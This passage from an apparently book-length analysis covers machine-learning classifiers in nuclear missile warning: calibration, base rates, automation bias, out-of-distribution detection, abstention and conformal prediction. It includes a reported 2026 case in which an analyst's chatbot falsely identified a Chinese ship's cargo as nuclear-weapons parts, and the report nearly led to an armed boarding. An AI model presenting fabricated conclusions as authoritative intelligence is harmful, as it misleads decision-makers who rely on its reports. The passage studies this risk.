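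Engineers can also calculate how often the sensor would detect a missile that doesn't exist yet, even if they don't know whether an enemy will build it. With the original noise and a threshold of 3, a missile half as bright as usual gives an average reading of 2 instead of 4, and the sensor will detect it on 16% of looks. With a large neural network, engineers would usually have to simulate the missile and test the network on it, and the result could change if the missile's shape or background were different.

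This advantage comes from simplicity more than from human authorship. The classifier that mistook a meteor for a missile was learned, but it had only two features, so an engineer could have seen from its weights that any sufficiently fast object would get a high score. A written speed limit would then have excluded the meteor, but it would also exclude any future missile that exceeded it. Hand-written filters also have the advantage that their results don't depend on the choice of training data. Their errors still depend on the scene, and the filter in Fu and colleagues' tests produced seven times as many false pixels on one collection as on another.

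Being able to read a rule is less useful for judging what an enemy intends. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the analysts who write such rules may be no better at identifying the signs of a coming attack than a training program is. During the Cold War, the KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It compared Soviet and American strength and was supposed to indicate when Soviet leaders would need to strike first. In the early 1980s, intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched the leadership's fear of an American attack. The program's assessments then reinforced that fear, and checking its formulas would not have revealed the bias in the reports.

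## Overconfident outputs and the people who read them

An officer who receives a warning from a learned classifier usually sees a verdict and a number, such as "missile, 0.99". The officer would naturally take this to mean a 99% chance of a missile, which is correct only if the classifier is right about 99% of the time when it gives that score. Engineers can check this only on events for which they know the correct answer. People can also misjudge an accurate score, or trust a report that has no score.

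### What a score of 0.99 means

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence scores match actual frequencies, so that 99 of every 100 tracks it scores at 0.99 are missiles. This doesn't mean that the system detects 99% of missiles, because it may give many real ones a low score. It also doesn't mean that 99% of its reports are right, since a system with a threshold of 0.5 also reports tracks scored at 0.6.

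To measure calibration, engineers take N test events with known answers and sort them into M bins by score. For each bin m they count the events, n_m, and compare the average score, c_m, with the share of events that really were missiles, f_m. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of events in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |f_m − c_m|, summed over the M bins.

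Here is an invented example with 1,000 tracks and three bins:

| Average score | Tracks | Really missiles | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 700 | 3% | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.040 |

The scores are off by 6.4 percentage points on average (an expected calibration error of 0.064), but by 20 points in the bin most likely to cause an alarm.

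Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gap between a classifier's scores and how often the scored events turn out to be attacks, and for rare events this average can be badly misleading. Suppose a system judges a million events, one of which is an attack. It gives 100 events, including the attack, a score of 0.99 and all the others a score of almost 0. The ECE is (100 / 1,000,000) × 0.98, or about 0.0001, which looks nearly perfect even though 99 of the 100 high scores are wrong. A classifier that gave every event a score of one in a million would have an ECE of zero, but it would be useless because it could not tell the attack from any other event.

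### How balanced training inflates the score

Training a classifier on equal numbers of real and false events inflates its scores most when real events are very rare. Suppose engineers train a classifier on half attacks and half non-attacks, and it gives an event a score of 0.99. If the classifier is calibrated on that mixture, 99 of every 100 events in the mixture with that score would be attacks.

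Now suppose that in use only one event in a million is an attack. Relative to attacks, non-attacks are about a million times as common as they were in training. For every 99 attacks with this score there will be about a million non-attacks, so the probability that the event is an attack is

99 / (99 + 999,999) ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000. The table gives the true probability for several scores, first with the Space Force's ratio of 1,200 false alarms to each real missile event and then with a million non-attacks to each attack.

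| Score after balanced training | True probability at 1,200 to 1 | True probability at 1,000,000 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.7% | 0.0009% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 0.01% |
| 0.9999 | 89% | 1% |
| 0.999999 | 99.9% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, an event needs a score of 0.999999 before it is as likely to be an attack as not. Checking whether scores that high are accurate takes a lot of data. If the classifier is calibrated, fewer than one non-attack in a million will score that high, so a test on 100,000 tracks would probably not include such a case.

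The score of 0.99 still means that an attack is 99 times as likely as a non-attack to produce sensor data like these. Engineers can convert this ratio into a probability by multiplying it by the odds of an attack before the alarm, but nobody knows those odds. If engineers assume a base rate that is 100 times too high, the resulting probability will also be about 100 times too high, as long as it is small. It might therefore be better to show officers the ratio itself, labelled as the strength of the evidence, and let them combine it with what they know about the political situation.

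### Confidence far from the training data

Correcting for the base rate assumes that the classifier has weighed the sensor data properly. On unfamiliar data it may not have, and its confidence can rise as the data become stranger. The logistic classifier that took a meteor for a missile shows why. Its sum z for a track with speed x₁ and climb x₂ is −4 + 2x₁ + 1.5x₂, and 0 stands for the average track in its archive. Moving the meteor further from that average in the same direction gives:

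| Track | Speed | Climb | z | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large meteor | 6 | −3 | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Twice as far from average | 12 | −6 | 11 | 0.99998 |
| Three times as far | 18 | −9 | 18.5 | 0.99999999 |

A faulty sensor that reported an impossible speed could therefore get a higher score than any real missile.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, proved that many neural networks behave in the same way. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is a common building block that leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. As long as the same units are switched on, the network is a linear formula. As an input moves further out in one direction, the units eventually stop switching on or off. From there the network's number for each class changes at a steady rate, and the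 gap between the leading class and the others almost always grows without limit. The network's confidence in the leading class then approaches 100%, whether or not the input has anything to do with that class.

The proof concerns inputs extremely far from the training data, and many real inputs can't go that far. A camera pixel, for example, has a maximum brightness. But Hein and colleagues also found that a network could be highly confident about images within the normal range that belonged to none of the classes it was trained to recognize. They could reduce this confidence by training the network to give low confidence on noise. Whether this training would work for a strange missile track depends on how much the track resembles the noise.

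### Recalibration and changed conditions

The usual repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling. A network calculates a number z_k for each class k, and engineers divide all of these numbers by a constant T before converting them into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T).

In the earlier example, the numbers for missile, aircraft and cloud were 1, −2 and −3, which gave "missile" a probability of 94%. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers this to 74%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the scaling changes the stated confidence but doesn't correct wrong verdicts. Engineers choose the T that best fits labelled examples kept out of training.

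Temperature scaling works very well under familiar conditions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the deep networks of the time were much more overconfident than older, smaller ones. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes had an expected calibration error of 16.5%, and temperature scaling cut it to 1.3%.

Two years later, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested such repairs under changed conditions in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They added blur, noise and other corruptions to images. Networks that temperature scaling had calibrated on clean images became less reliable as the corruption grew stronger. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked best, but its calibration also got worse.

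*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer large image models, trained on very broad collections of data, tended to be underconfident on familiar images but better calibrated than older networks when conditions changed. Recalibration fixed the underconfidence, but it became less reliable as conditions changed more, and it sometimes made calibration worse. In missile warning, an underconfident model may score a real missile below the reporting threshold.

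Recalibration needs labelled examples from the conditions in which the system will work. The US Air Force's experimental target-recognition program reported 90% confidence when its accuracy was about 25%. Engineers could have corrected that figure only with labelled data from the second sensor, and that data would already have revealed the problem. In nuclear warning, engineers can recalibrate with data from clouds, satellites and test launches, but not from a real attack, because there are no examples of one.

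### How people respond to a machine's advice

An officer doesn't have to accept a classifier's score, however high it is. Some people trust machines too much (automation bias), while others reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable (algorithm aversion). In missile warning, automation bias can lead a crew to believe a classifier's false alarm, and algorithm aversion can lead a crew to dismiss a real attack.

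*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the subject with a military task. It tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an adversary. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some identifying features hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

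In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, participants changed their answer 23% of the time. Their likelihood of doing so after AI advice depended on their background in AI, measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a "beginner's bubble", in which people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it.

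These rates measure how often participants changed an answer, and a change could correct a mistake as well as cause one, so the curve is indirect evidence of automation bias. Participants who had done badly in practice provide more direct evidence. Among them, those with more background in AI used its advice better, and their accuracy in using it rose from around 50% to nearly 70%.

Telling people that the algorithm had undergone extensive testing raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points, mainly among people who already trusted AI. Skill at the task seems to have mattered more. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. If this carries over to warning crews, teaching them to read the raw sensor data may protect them better than telling them how thoroughly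 the classifier was tested.

Few experiments have used military participants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer against a guide. Across all trials in these rounds that included AI advice, right or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and civilians in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after statistical adjustment for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

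The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described an adviser as extensively tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the results, though the experiment could not isolate the cause. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widespread. The cadets were also much better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice rounds correct, compared with 52% for the civilians.

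Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 44% and 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. These figures probably exaggerate algorithm aversion, because the published comparison seems to include trials in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to change the answer. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds included AI advice, which makes about 519 trials in all. The comparison uses 516.

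The task also differs from missile warning in that nothing was at stake, the cadets were not trained warning officers, and the advice was as likely to be wrong as right. A system that is nearly always right may be harder to doubt. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The experiment also could not test whether people overlook a danger when a machine gives no alert, which is how automation bias would contribute to a missed attack.

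Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of an officer who rejected a confident warning. In 1983 the Soviet warning computer gave its alarm the highest reliability rating, and he reported it as false. He was right, but in a real attack the same scepticism would have delayed the warning. Petrov doubted the system partly because it was new. An officer would not have that reason to doubt a classifier that had run for twenty years without a false alarm.

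Rejecting a machine's output has also killed people. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgement instead. Training officers simply to distrust machines would therefore lead them to reject correct outputs instead of accepting wrong ones.

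Kahn and colleagues summarise research which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or take too much effort to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The Defense Innovation Unit wants each alert to include the reasoning behind it. This could help an analyst who has time to check the reasoning against the original data, but if the analyst has only a few seconds, it may only make the alert more persuasive.

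### The Chinese ship in 2026

In September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that an AI error had nearly caused a military operation against a Chinese ship that spring, during the American war with Iran. The AI was a language model that an analyst used to interpret intelligence, not a classifier attached to a missile sensor, and nobody received a warning of an attack.

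Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which relays CNN's account, describes an analyst at US Special Operations Command who had intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The analyst put it into a chatbot, which combined material from open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or built for the government. The analyst had AI write up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports, then sent the result to others.

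The report caused immediate alarm, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

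CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. US Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). An armed American operation to board a Chinese vessel could have escalated, though it might not have led to war.

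A human check of the underlying intelligence stopped the operation. There was time for one because a cargo ship moves slowly and forces can turn back from a boarding until the last moment. If officials had needed as long to examine a missile warning, the missiles might have landed first. The check also came very late, after people at several stages had treated the report as sound enough to act on.

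The report's format may partly explain why. Military decision-makers are used to relying on standard intelligence reports, and Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar layout apparently made the analysis look like a conventional product. Like an inflated score, the layout raised readers' confidence without adding evidence. It was harder to correct than a score, because a prose report contains no number that engineers can compare with the frequency of errors.

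Base rates matter here as they do for missile tracks. Suppose that one ship in 100,000 carries parts for nuclear weapons and that a chatbot falsely reports them in one manifest in 1,000. For every real shipment it finds, it will produce about 100 false reports, so about 99% of its reports will be wrong. An analyst who had seen it handle hundreds of manifests correctly might still trust its next report of weapons parts.

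The armed forces had no common procedure for catching such an error. Schuler reports CNN's finding that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying their outputs. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that, a few days after the story appeared, three senators demanded investigations into reported AI failures in military and intelligence operations. They warned that unreliable data and AI-generated falsehoods could lead to lethal mistakes.

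## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to classify them

The classifier that scored a meteor at 0.97 could only label an input as a missile or not a missile. Engineers can add abstention, in which the classifier gives no label and the case goes to a person or another system. To decide when a classifier should abstain, they often use out-of-distribution detection, which tests whether an input is unlike the training data.

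A program calculates a score s(x) for how familiar the input x looks, then compares it with a limit τ. The classifier gives its verdict if s(x) is at least τ and abstains otherwise. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) describes a typical choice of τ, which lets 95% of familiar inputs pass. Engineers need only familiar inputs to set this limit, but they can't set the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector will catch, because that depends on what those inputs look like.

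### Ways of scoring unfamiliarity

The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. If the classifier gives class k a probability p_k, the score is

s(x) = max p_k, taken over all classes.

This takes almost no extra computing, but a network can become more confident as inputs get stranger, so a very strange input may pass.

A distance detector instead measures how far an input lies from the training examples. Let φ(x) be the features that the network calculates for x, μ_k the average features of class k, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance to class k is

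d_k(x) = (φ(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_k).

If the features are uncorrelated, a detector can measure how far an input is from a class by counting how many standard deviations the input is from the class average on each feature, squaring those numbers and adding them up. An input is unfamiliar if it is far from every class.

The table shows both scores for the earlier tracks. We assume that the missiles, aircraft and clouds in the archive are centred on the examples used before, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each feature. About 95% of familiar tracks then have a squared distance below 6.

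| Track | Verdict and confidence | Squared distance to nearest class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar missile | Missile, 0.82 | 0 |
| Aircraft using its afterburner | Not a missile, 0.62 | 0 |
| New missile on a low path | Not a missile, 0.82 | 16 |
| Large meteor | Missile, 0.97 | 128 |

With a confidence limit of 0.8, the classifier abstains only on the aircraft, a familiar object it would have classified correctly. With a distance limit of 6, it abstains on the new missile and the meteor, both of which it would have misclassified. But the distance score can't be used to distinguish the missile, which is an attack, from the meteor, which is harmless.

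The weakness of distance is that it depends on which features are used. A missile with an ordinary speed and climb but a strange brightness would have a distance of 0 here, because brightness isn't one of the features. Krumpl and colleagues found that the best layer of a neural network to take features from varied with the data. Early layers worked best for some medical images and later ones for everyday photographs.

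Density models estimate how probable an input is, given the training data, and flag improbable ones. They can fail when an input consists of many measurements. Suppose it has 100 independent readings, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability density is highest when every reading is exactly 0, but real inputs almost always have some high readings and some low ones. A dead sensor that returned the average value for every reading would therefore be rated more probable than any real scene, so the model would not flag it.

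Another approach is to train several networks from different random starting points and abstain when they disagree. A version that needs less computation runs one network several times with random parts switched off. Disagreement is a useful warning sign, but agreement is weaker evidence that the classification is right, because the networks learned from the same data. If missiles are the only fast objects in that data, all the networks may mistake a meteor for a missile.

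### Chow's rule

Unfamiliarity is one reason to abstain. Another is ambiguity, as with the aircraft in the table. Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, gives the best point at which to abstain on ambiguous cases if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Let a wrong verdict cost 1, a correct one nothing, and abstention c. Choosing the most probable class has an expected cost of 1 − max p_k, so the classifier should abstain when

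max p_k ≤ 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for declining to classify, c, is 0.2 and the penalty for an error is 1. A missile-warning classifier with two classes would then report a missile when the probability p that a track is a missile is above 0.8, dismiss the track when p is below 0.2, and refer anything in between for review.

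To allow for errors of unequal cost, let C_f and C_m again be the costs of a false report and a missed missile, and let C_r be the cost of referring a track to a person. Reporting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_f, and dismissing has an expected cost of p × C_m. As long as referral is cheap enough to be worthwhile at all, the classifier should

- report a missile if p > 1 − C_r / C_f
- dismiss the track if p < C_r / C_m
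- refer it otherwise.

Suppose the cost of referring a track to a person (C_r) is 1, the cost of a false alarm (C_f) is 1,000 and the cost of a missed attack (C_m) is 100,000. The system then reports tracks whose probability of being an attack is above 0.999, dismisses those below 0.00001 and refers the rest. If people are so short of time that C_r rises to 500, the limits become 0.5 and 0.005. Once C_r passes about 990, referral is never worthwhile. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of abstaining varies from case to case. In warning, that cost could be higher for a missile eight minutes away than for one 30 minutes away.

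*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The 2020 paper points out that the rule only needs to know which side of each limit the probability falls on. That makes the rule practical when the limits are 0.2 and 0.8, but it is much harder to tell whether a track's probability is above or below 0.00001. The rule also does not replace a test for unfamiliar inputs, because it would still classify a meteor with a score of 0.97 as a missile when the limit is 0.8.

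### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, doesn't need accurate probabilities. Instead of a single verdict, it gives a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The common "split" version works like this:

1. Engineers set aside n labelled examples that they did not use in training.
2. For each one, they calculate how badly the correct label fits, for example 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave it.
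3. They sort these n misfit scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit q. Here α is the error rate they will accept.
4. For a new input, the program keeps every label whose misfit score is at most q.

With 999 examples and α = 0.05, q is the 950th smallest score. If the program keeps only one label, the system can use that label as its verdict. If it keeps both "missile" and "not a missile", or neither, the system abstains.

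The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label at least 95% of the time if the data are exchangeable, meaning that the new case was equally likely to have appeared in any position among the old ones. Its misfit score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that this step fails under distribution shift, because the new case is no longer equally likely to be any of the points. A first nuclear attack would be such a case, so the 95% guarantee would not apply to it.

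Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average over all events. If one event in a million is an attack, a system could leave "attack" out of the set every time one occurs and still be right far more than 95% of the time. Engineers can ask for a separate guarantee for attacks, but they would need examples of attacks to calculate q. For 95% coverage, they would need at least 19 examples, because with fewer, the position (n + 1) × 0.95 is greater than n. For 99.9% coverage, they would need at least 999. With no examples, the only way to guarantee coverage of attacks is to include "attack" in the set for every event, which makes the set useless as a warning.

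Several extensions relax the assumption. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) weights the data, for instance so that recent data count more, which reduces the loss of coverage when conditions drift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the guarantee if engineers know how much more or less common each input has become, or can estimate it from many unlabelled inputs from the new conditions. No such collection would exist when the first missiles appeared. For arbitrary and unknown shifts, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a weaker guarantee, that coverage holds on average over a stream of data. This could suit a system that sorts thousands of tracks, but would help little with a single decision about retaliation.

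### Inputs close to the training data and far from it

Researchers usually report results separately for "near" and "far" inputs. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) defines near inputs as belonging to new classes that resemble the familiar ones, and far inputs as substantially different in content or setting. Krumpl and colleagues compared 23 detectors and added "extreme" inputs, which were unrelated to the task. In one test, the familiar data were photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and the extreme inputs were small images of handwritten digits and clothing. The table shows how many unfamiliar images passed as familiar when the limit let 95% of familiar images pass. The ranges cover the different test sets. PRISM is Krumpl and colleagues' own method, which combines distance with a second measure of unfamiliarity and uses several layers.

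| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest class probability | 76–86% | 60–71% | 63–78% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 70–81% | 26–43% | 0–3% |
| PRISM | 70–83% | 9–43% | 0% |

Most near images passed all three detectors. Confidence was also unreliable for detecting extreme images, and another detector that uses the network's raw outputs let all of them through. No detector was best throughout. One variant of the distance method let through 60–69% of near images, fewer than PRISM, but it let through more far images than PRISM did.

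*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) found a similar gap with a model that links images to text. The model let through 61% of images in one near set and 18% in one far set. However, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that researchers divided the ImageNet test sets into near and far partly by how hard they were to detect, so some of this gap follows from the definitions. Some of the failures are also debatable, because Krumpl and colleagues found hot-air balloons labelled as unfamiliar in the hardest set, although ImageNet has a class for balloons.

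Tuning a detector on examples of unfamiliar data can make it depend on those examples. In Krumpl and colleagues' comparison, a detector tuned this way had an average AUROC of 98% on medical images but only 54% on ImageNet. AUROC, a common measure of detectors, is the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) likewise found that training on example outliers gave the best results on standard benchmarks but poor results in a larger test. Engineers who tuned a warning system on simulated attacks might therefore get a detector that recognises little besides those simulations.

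### Tests on radar and infrared data

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JointHRRP-Net*, tested a network on simulated radar echoes from 12 types of aircraft under several kinds of simultaneous jamming. They trained it to recognise nine types and treated the other three as unknown. It accepted 99.75% of the echoes from known aircraft and had an AUROC of 90.5%, which is encouraging because earlier tests of this kind mostly used fairly clean signals. But accepting nearly all known aircraft probably meant accepting many unknown ones too. If the scores for known and unknown aircraft were normally distributed with equal spread, the network would have rejected only about one unknown echo in six.

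*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) tested several detectors on radar images of ships. The accuracy of a model trained on one collection of images and tested on another fell to almost zero for some types of ship. In one such case, accuracy averaged across types was 43%, but a class-based score still ranked correct classifications above wrong ones 76% of the time. A detector can therefore give some warning that a classifier is failing, but the warning is far from reliable.

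*Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) reported AUROCs of 96% at 1,000 metres and 88% at 3,000 metres for detecting unknown vehicles in thermal images of military and civilian vehicles. The 3,000-metre figure varied widely between runs, but a decline makes sense because a distant vehicle covers fewer pixels. A warning satellite is thousands of times further from its targets, though a rocket plume is much brighter than a vehicle.

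These tests all start with an image or echo of a target that has already been detected. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) report that even their best system missed more than 40% of the drones in thermal images. A test for unfamiliarity that came after detection would never be applied to those drones. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) measured how many unknown objects in ordinary photographs an object detector both found and marked as unknown. With one of the better scores for unfamiliarity, the detector did both for 17% of objects similar to the training classes and 10% of dissimilar ones. It overlooked the dissimilar objects more often, even though very strange inputs are often the easiest to recognise as strange once a system examines them.

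### Why no detector works in general

Better detectors can't remove all of these failures. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that no single training method, given enough data, can get as close as desired to the best possible detector for every set of familiar and unfamiliar inputs it may face.

The difficulty is clearest when the two kinds of input overlap. Let f_in(x) be how often the data x occur among familiar events, f_out(x) how often they occur among unfamiliar ones, and a the share of events that are unfamiliar. If both errors count equally, the best detector flags x when

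a × f_out(x) > (1 − a) × f_in(x).

Training data contain only familiar events, so they show f_in but not f_out or a. If an attack begins with launches that look exactly like tests, no amount of data on past tests will show whether to flag them.

Fang and colleagues also proved that learning can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Any finite collection of examples leaves gaps, and the detector has to treat inputs that fall in them as either ordinary events that haven't occurred yet or something new. This theorem covers detectors of limited flexibility, but *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves a similar result without that limit, even if the amount of data needed may differ from one situation to another.

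Both groups also found conditions under which detection can be learned. Garov and Chaudhuri showed that it can be if unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance from familiar ones. A detector that accepts only inputs within that distance of a training example will then never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will accept almost every familiar one as the examples accumulate. Fang, Li and colleagues extended the impossibility results to AUC, another name for AUROC, in a longer version of their work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They also noted that detection can be learned when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the training images in content and style.

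The theorems don't show that a particular detector will fail. Garov and Chaudhuri think practical methods may succeed because real data have helpful properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In missile warning, the enemy partly decides how wide that gap is by choosing its weapons, launch sites and timing.

### Fifty referrals for every thousand ordinary events

Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar events and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If its scores for both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, its AUROC would be 99%, which is much better than the results for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data.

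The detector refers 50 of every 1,000 ordinary events to people. It also refers 95% of unfamiliar events, so if one occurs for every 1,000 ordinary ones, about 98% of referrals are ordinary events. At the Space Force's rate of 6,500 potential missile events a month, there would be about 325 referrals, or 11 a day. A crew could probably handle that, but its members would get used to finding nothing unusual. The detector would also miss one in 20 unfamiliar events, and the classifier would label them as usual.

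The 5% figure holds only while ordinary events stay the same. If exercises and changed sensor settings in a crisis raised every familiar event's strangeness score by one standard deviation, the detector would flag 26% of them. Published results can hide this problem. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) reports that researchers usually tune the limit for unknown radar targets on a few test samples. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a paper on identifying radio transmitters, reports errors separately for a limit set on data from the new conditions and for a limit fixed in advance. A warning system would have to use a limit fixed in advance, because its operators would have no data from a future attack to set it on.

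### What abstention does in a warning chain

Declining to classify an input is useful only if someone has time to review it. An analyst who needed four minutes to check an unfamiliar track could finish before a missile with a 30-minute flight arrived, but might not if the flight took eight minutes. A Patriot crew with a few seconds to act would gain little from a message that the software could not classify a track. If 100 unfamiliar tracks appeared together, checking them one by one would take more than six hours. Software could group them as one event if it detected that they were related.

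Designers also have to decide what happens if nobody answers a referral in time. Treating an unanswered referral as harmless can cause a missed attack, while treating it as an attack can cause a false alarm. In automated retaliation, abstention prevents a mistaken response only if the system blocks the response until a person decides.

A real attack may be the most unusual input the system ever receives. If so, a good detector of unfamiliar inputs will withhold the classifier's verdict when leaders most want one. This might be the right result, because the verdict would be unreliable. But the system's performance in an attack would then depend mainly on the people or rules that took over, so the classifier's accuracy on ordinary events would be a poor guide to it.

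Some systems use unfamiliarity itself as the signal. *GEPC* (2026) treats radar images of empty sea as familiar, so that ships stand out as unfamiliar. A warning system could do the same with quiet missile fields, but unfamiliarity alone is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose the detector flags 95% of attacks and 5% of ordinary events, and that in a crisis one event in 100 is an attack. The chance that a flagged event is an attack is then

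0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16.

Officers who took "unknown" to mean "attack" would be wrong about five times in six. If the crisis also made ordinary events look less familiar, so that the detector flagged 26% of them, only about 4% of flagged events would be attacks.

An enemy might deliberately make the classifier abstain, for example by releasing strange objects to occupy the analysts during an attack. Raising the threshold for abstention would send fewer inputs to the analysts, but the classifier would then classify more unfamiliar inputs.

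One way to address these problems is to give unknown events their own kind of alert, which would report that the classifier had no verdict and show the raw readings from each sensor. It would not count as one of the two confirmations that dual phenomenology requires. Analysts could compare these readings, as officers did in 1979 and 1980, to tell a fault from a real object. A separate alert avoids forcing the event into the wrong class, but someone still has to investigate it in time.

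The system could also fall back on simpler physical rules when the classifier abstains. For example, it could exclude any object moving faster than 11 kilometres a second, the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. This would exclude most meteors but no ballistic missiles, since a missile that fast would not come back down. Engineers could write this rule without examples of meteors or missiles, but it would not exclude research rockets and would work only if the sensor measured the speed correctly.

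The physical rules could cause most of the false alarms even if they handled few events. Suppose that out of 1,000 events that are not attacks, the classifier handles 950 and wrongly reports one in 10,000 of them as an attack, while the rules handle the other 50 and wrongly report one in 200. The classifier then produces an average of 0.095 false alarms and the rules 0.25, so the 5% of events that the rules handle cause about 72% of the false alarms. Engineers could work out from the rules which strange objects would cause those alarms. To measure the rules' error rate, though, they would need to test them on events the classifier declined, because the rate might be much lower on typical events.

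## Deceiving learned sensors

A meteor may confuse a classifier, but an enemy can also design an input to confuse it. Spoofing means deliberately producing signals or data that cause a sensor or classifier to report something false, and it is much older than machine learning.

### Ghost aircraft and decoys

In the early 1960s the CIA wanted to know how small an aircraft Soviet radars could detect. In a project called Palladium, its engineers received a radar's pulses and sent them back with a changing delay, so that operators saw an aircraft that didn't exist. Poteat describes in *Engineering in the CIA* using the equipment from a destroyer during the Cuban missile crisis. Cuban fighters took off to intercept the false aircraft, and one pilot radioed that he had it in sight and was about to fire. He was probably seeing what his controllers had told him to expect, so his report only looked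 like independent confirmation of the radar.

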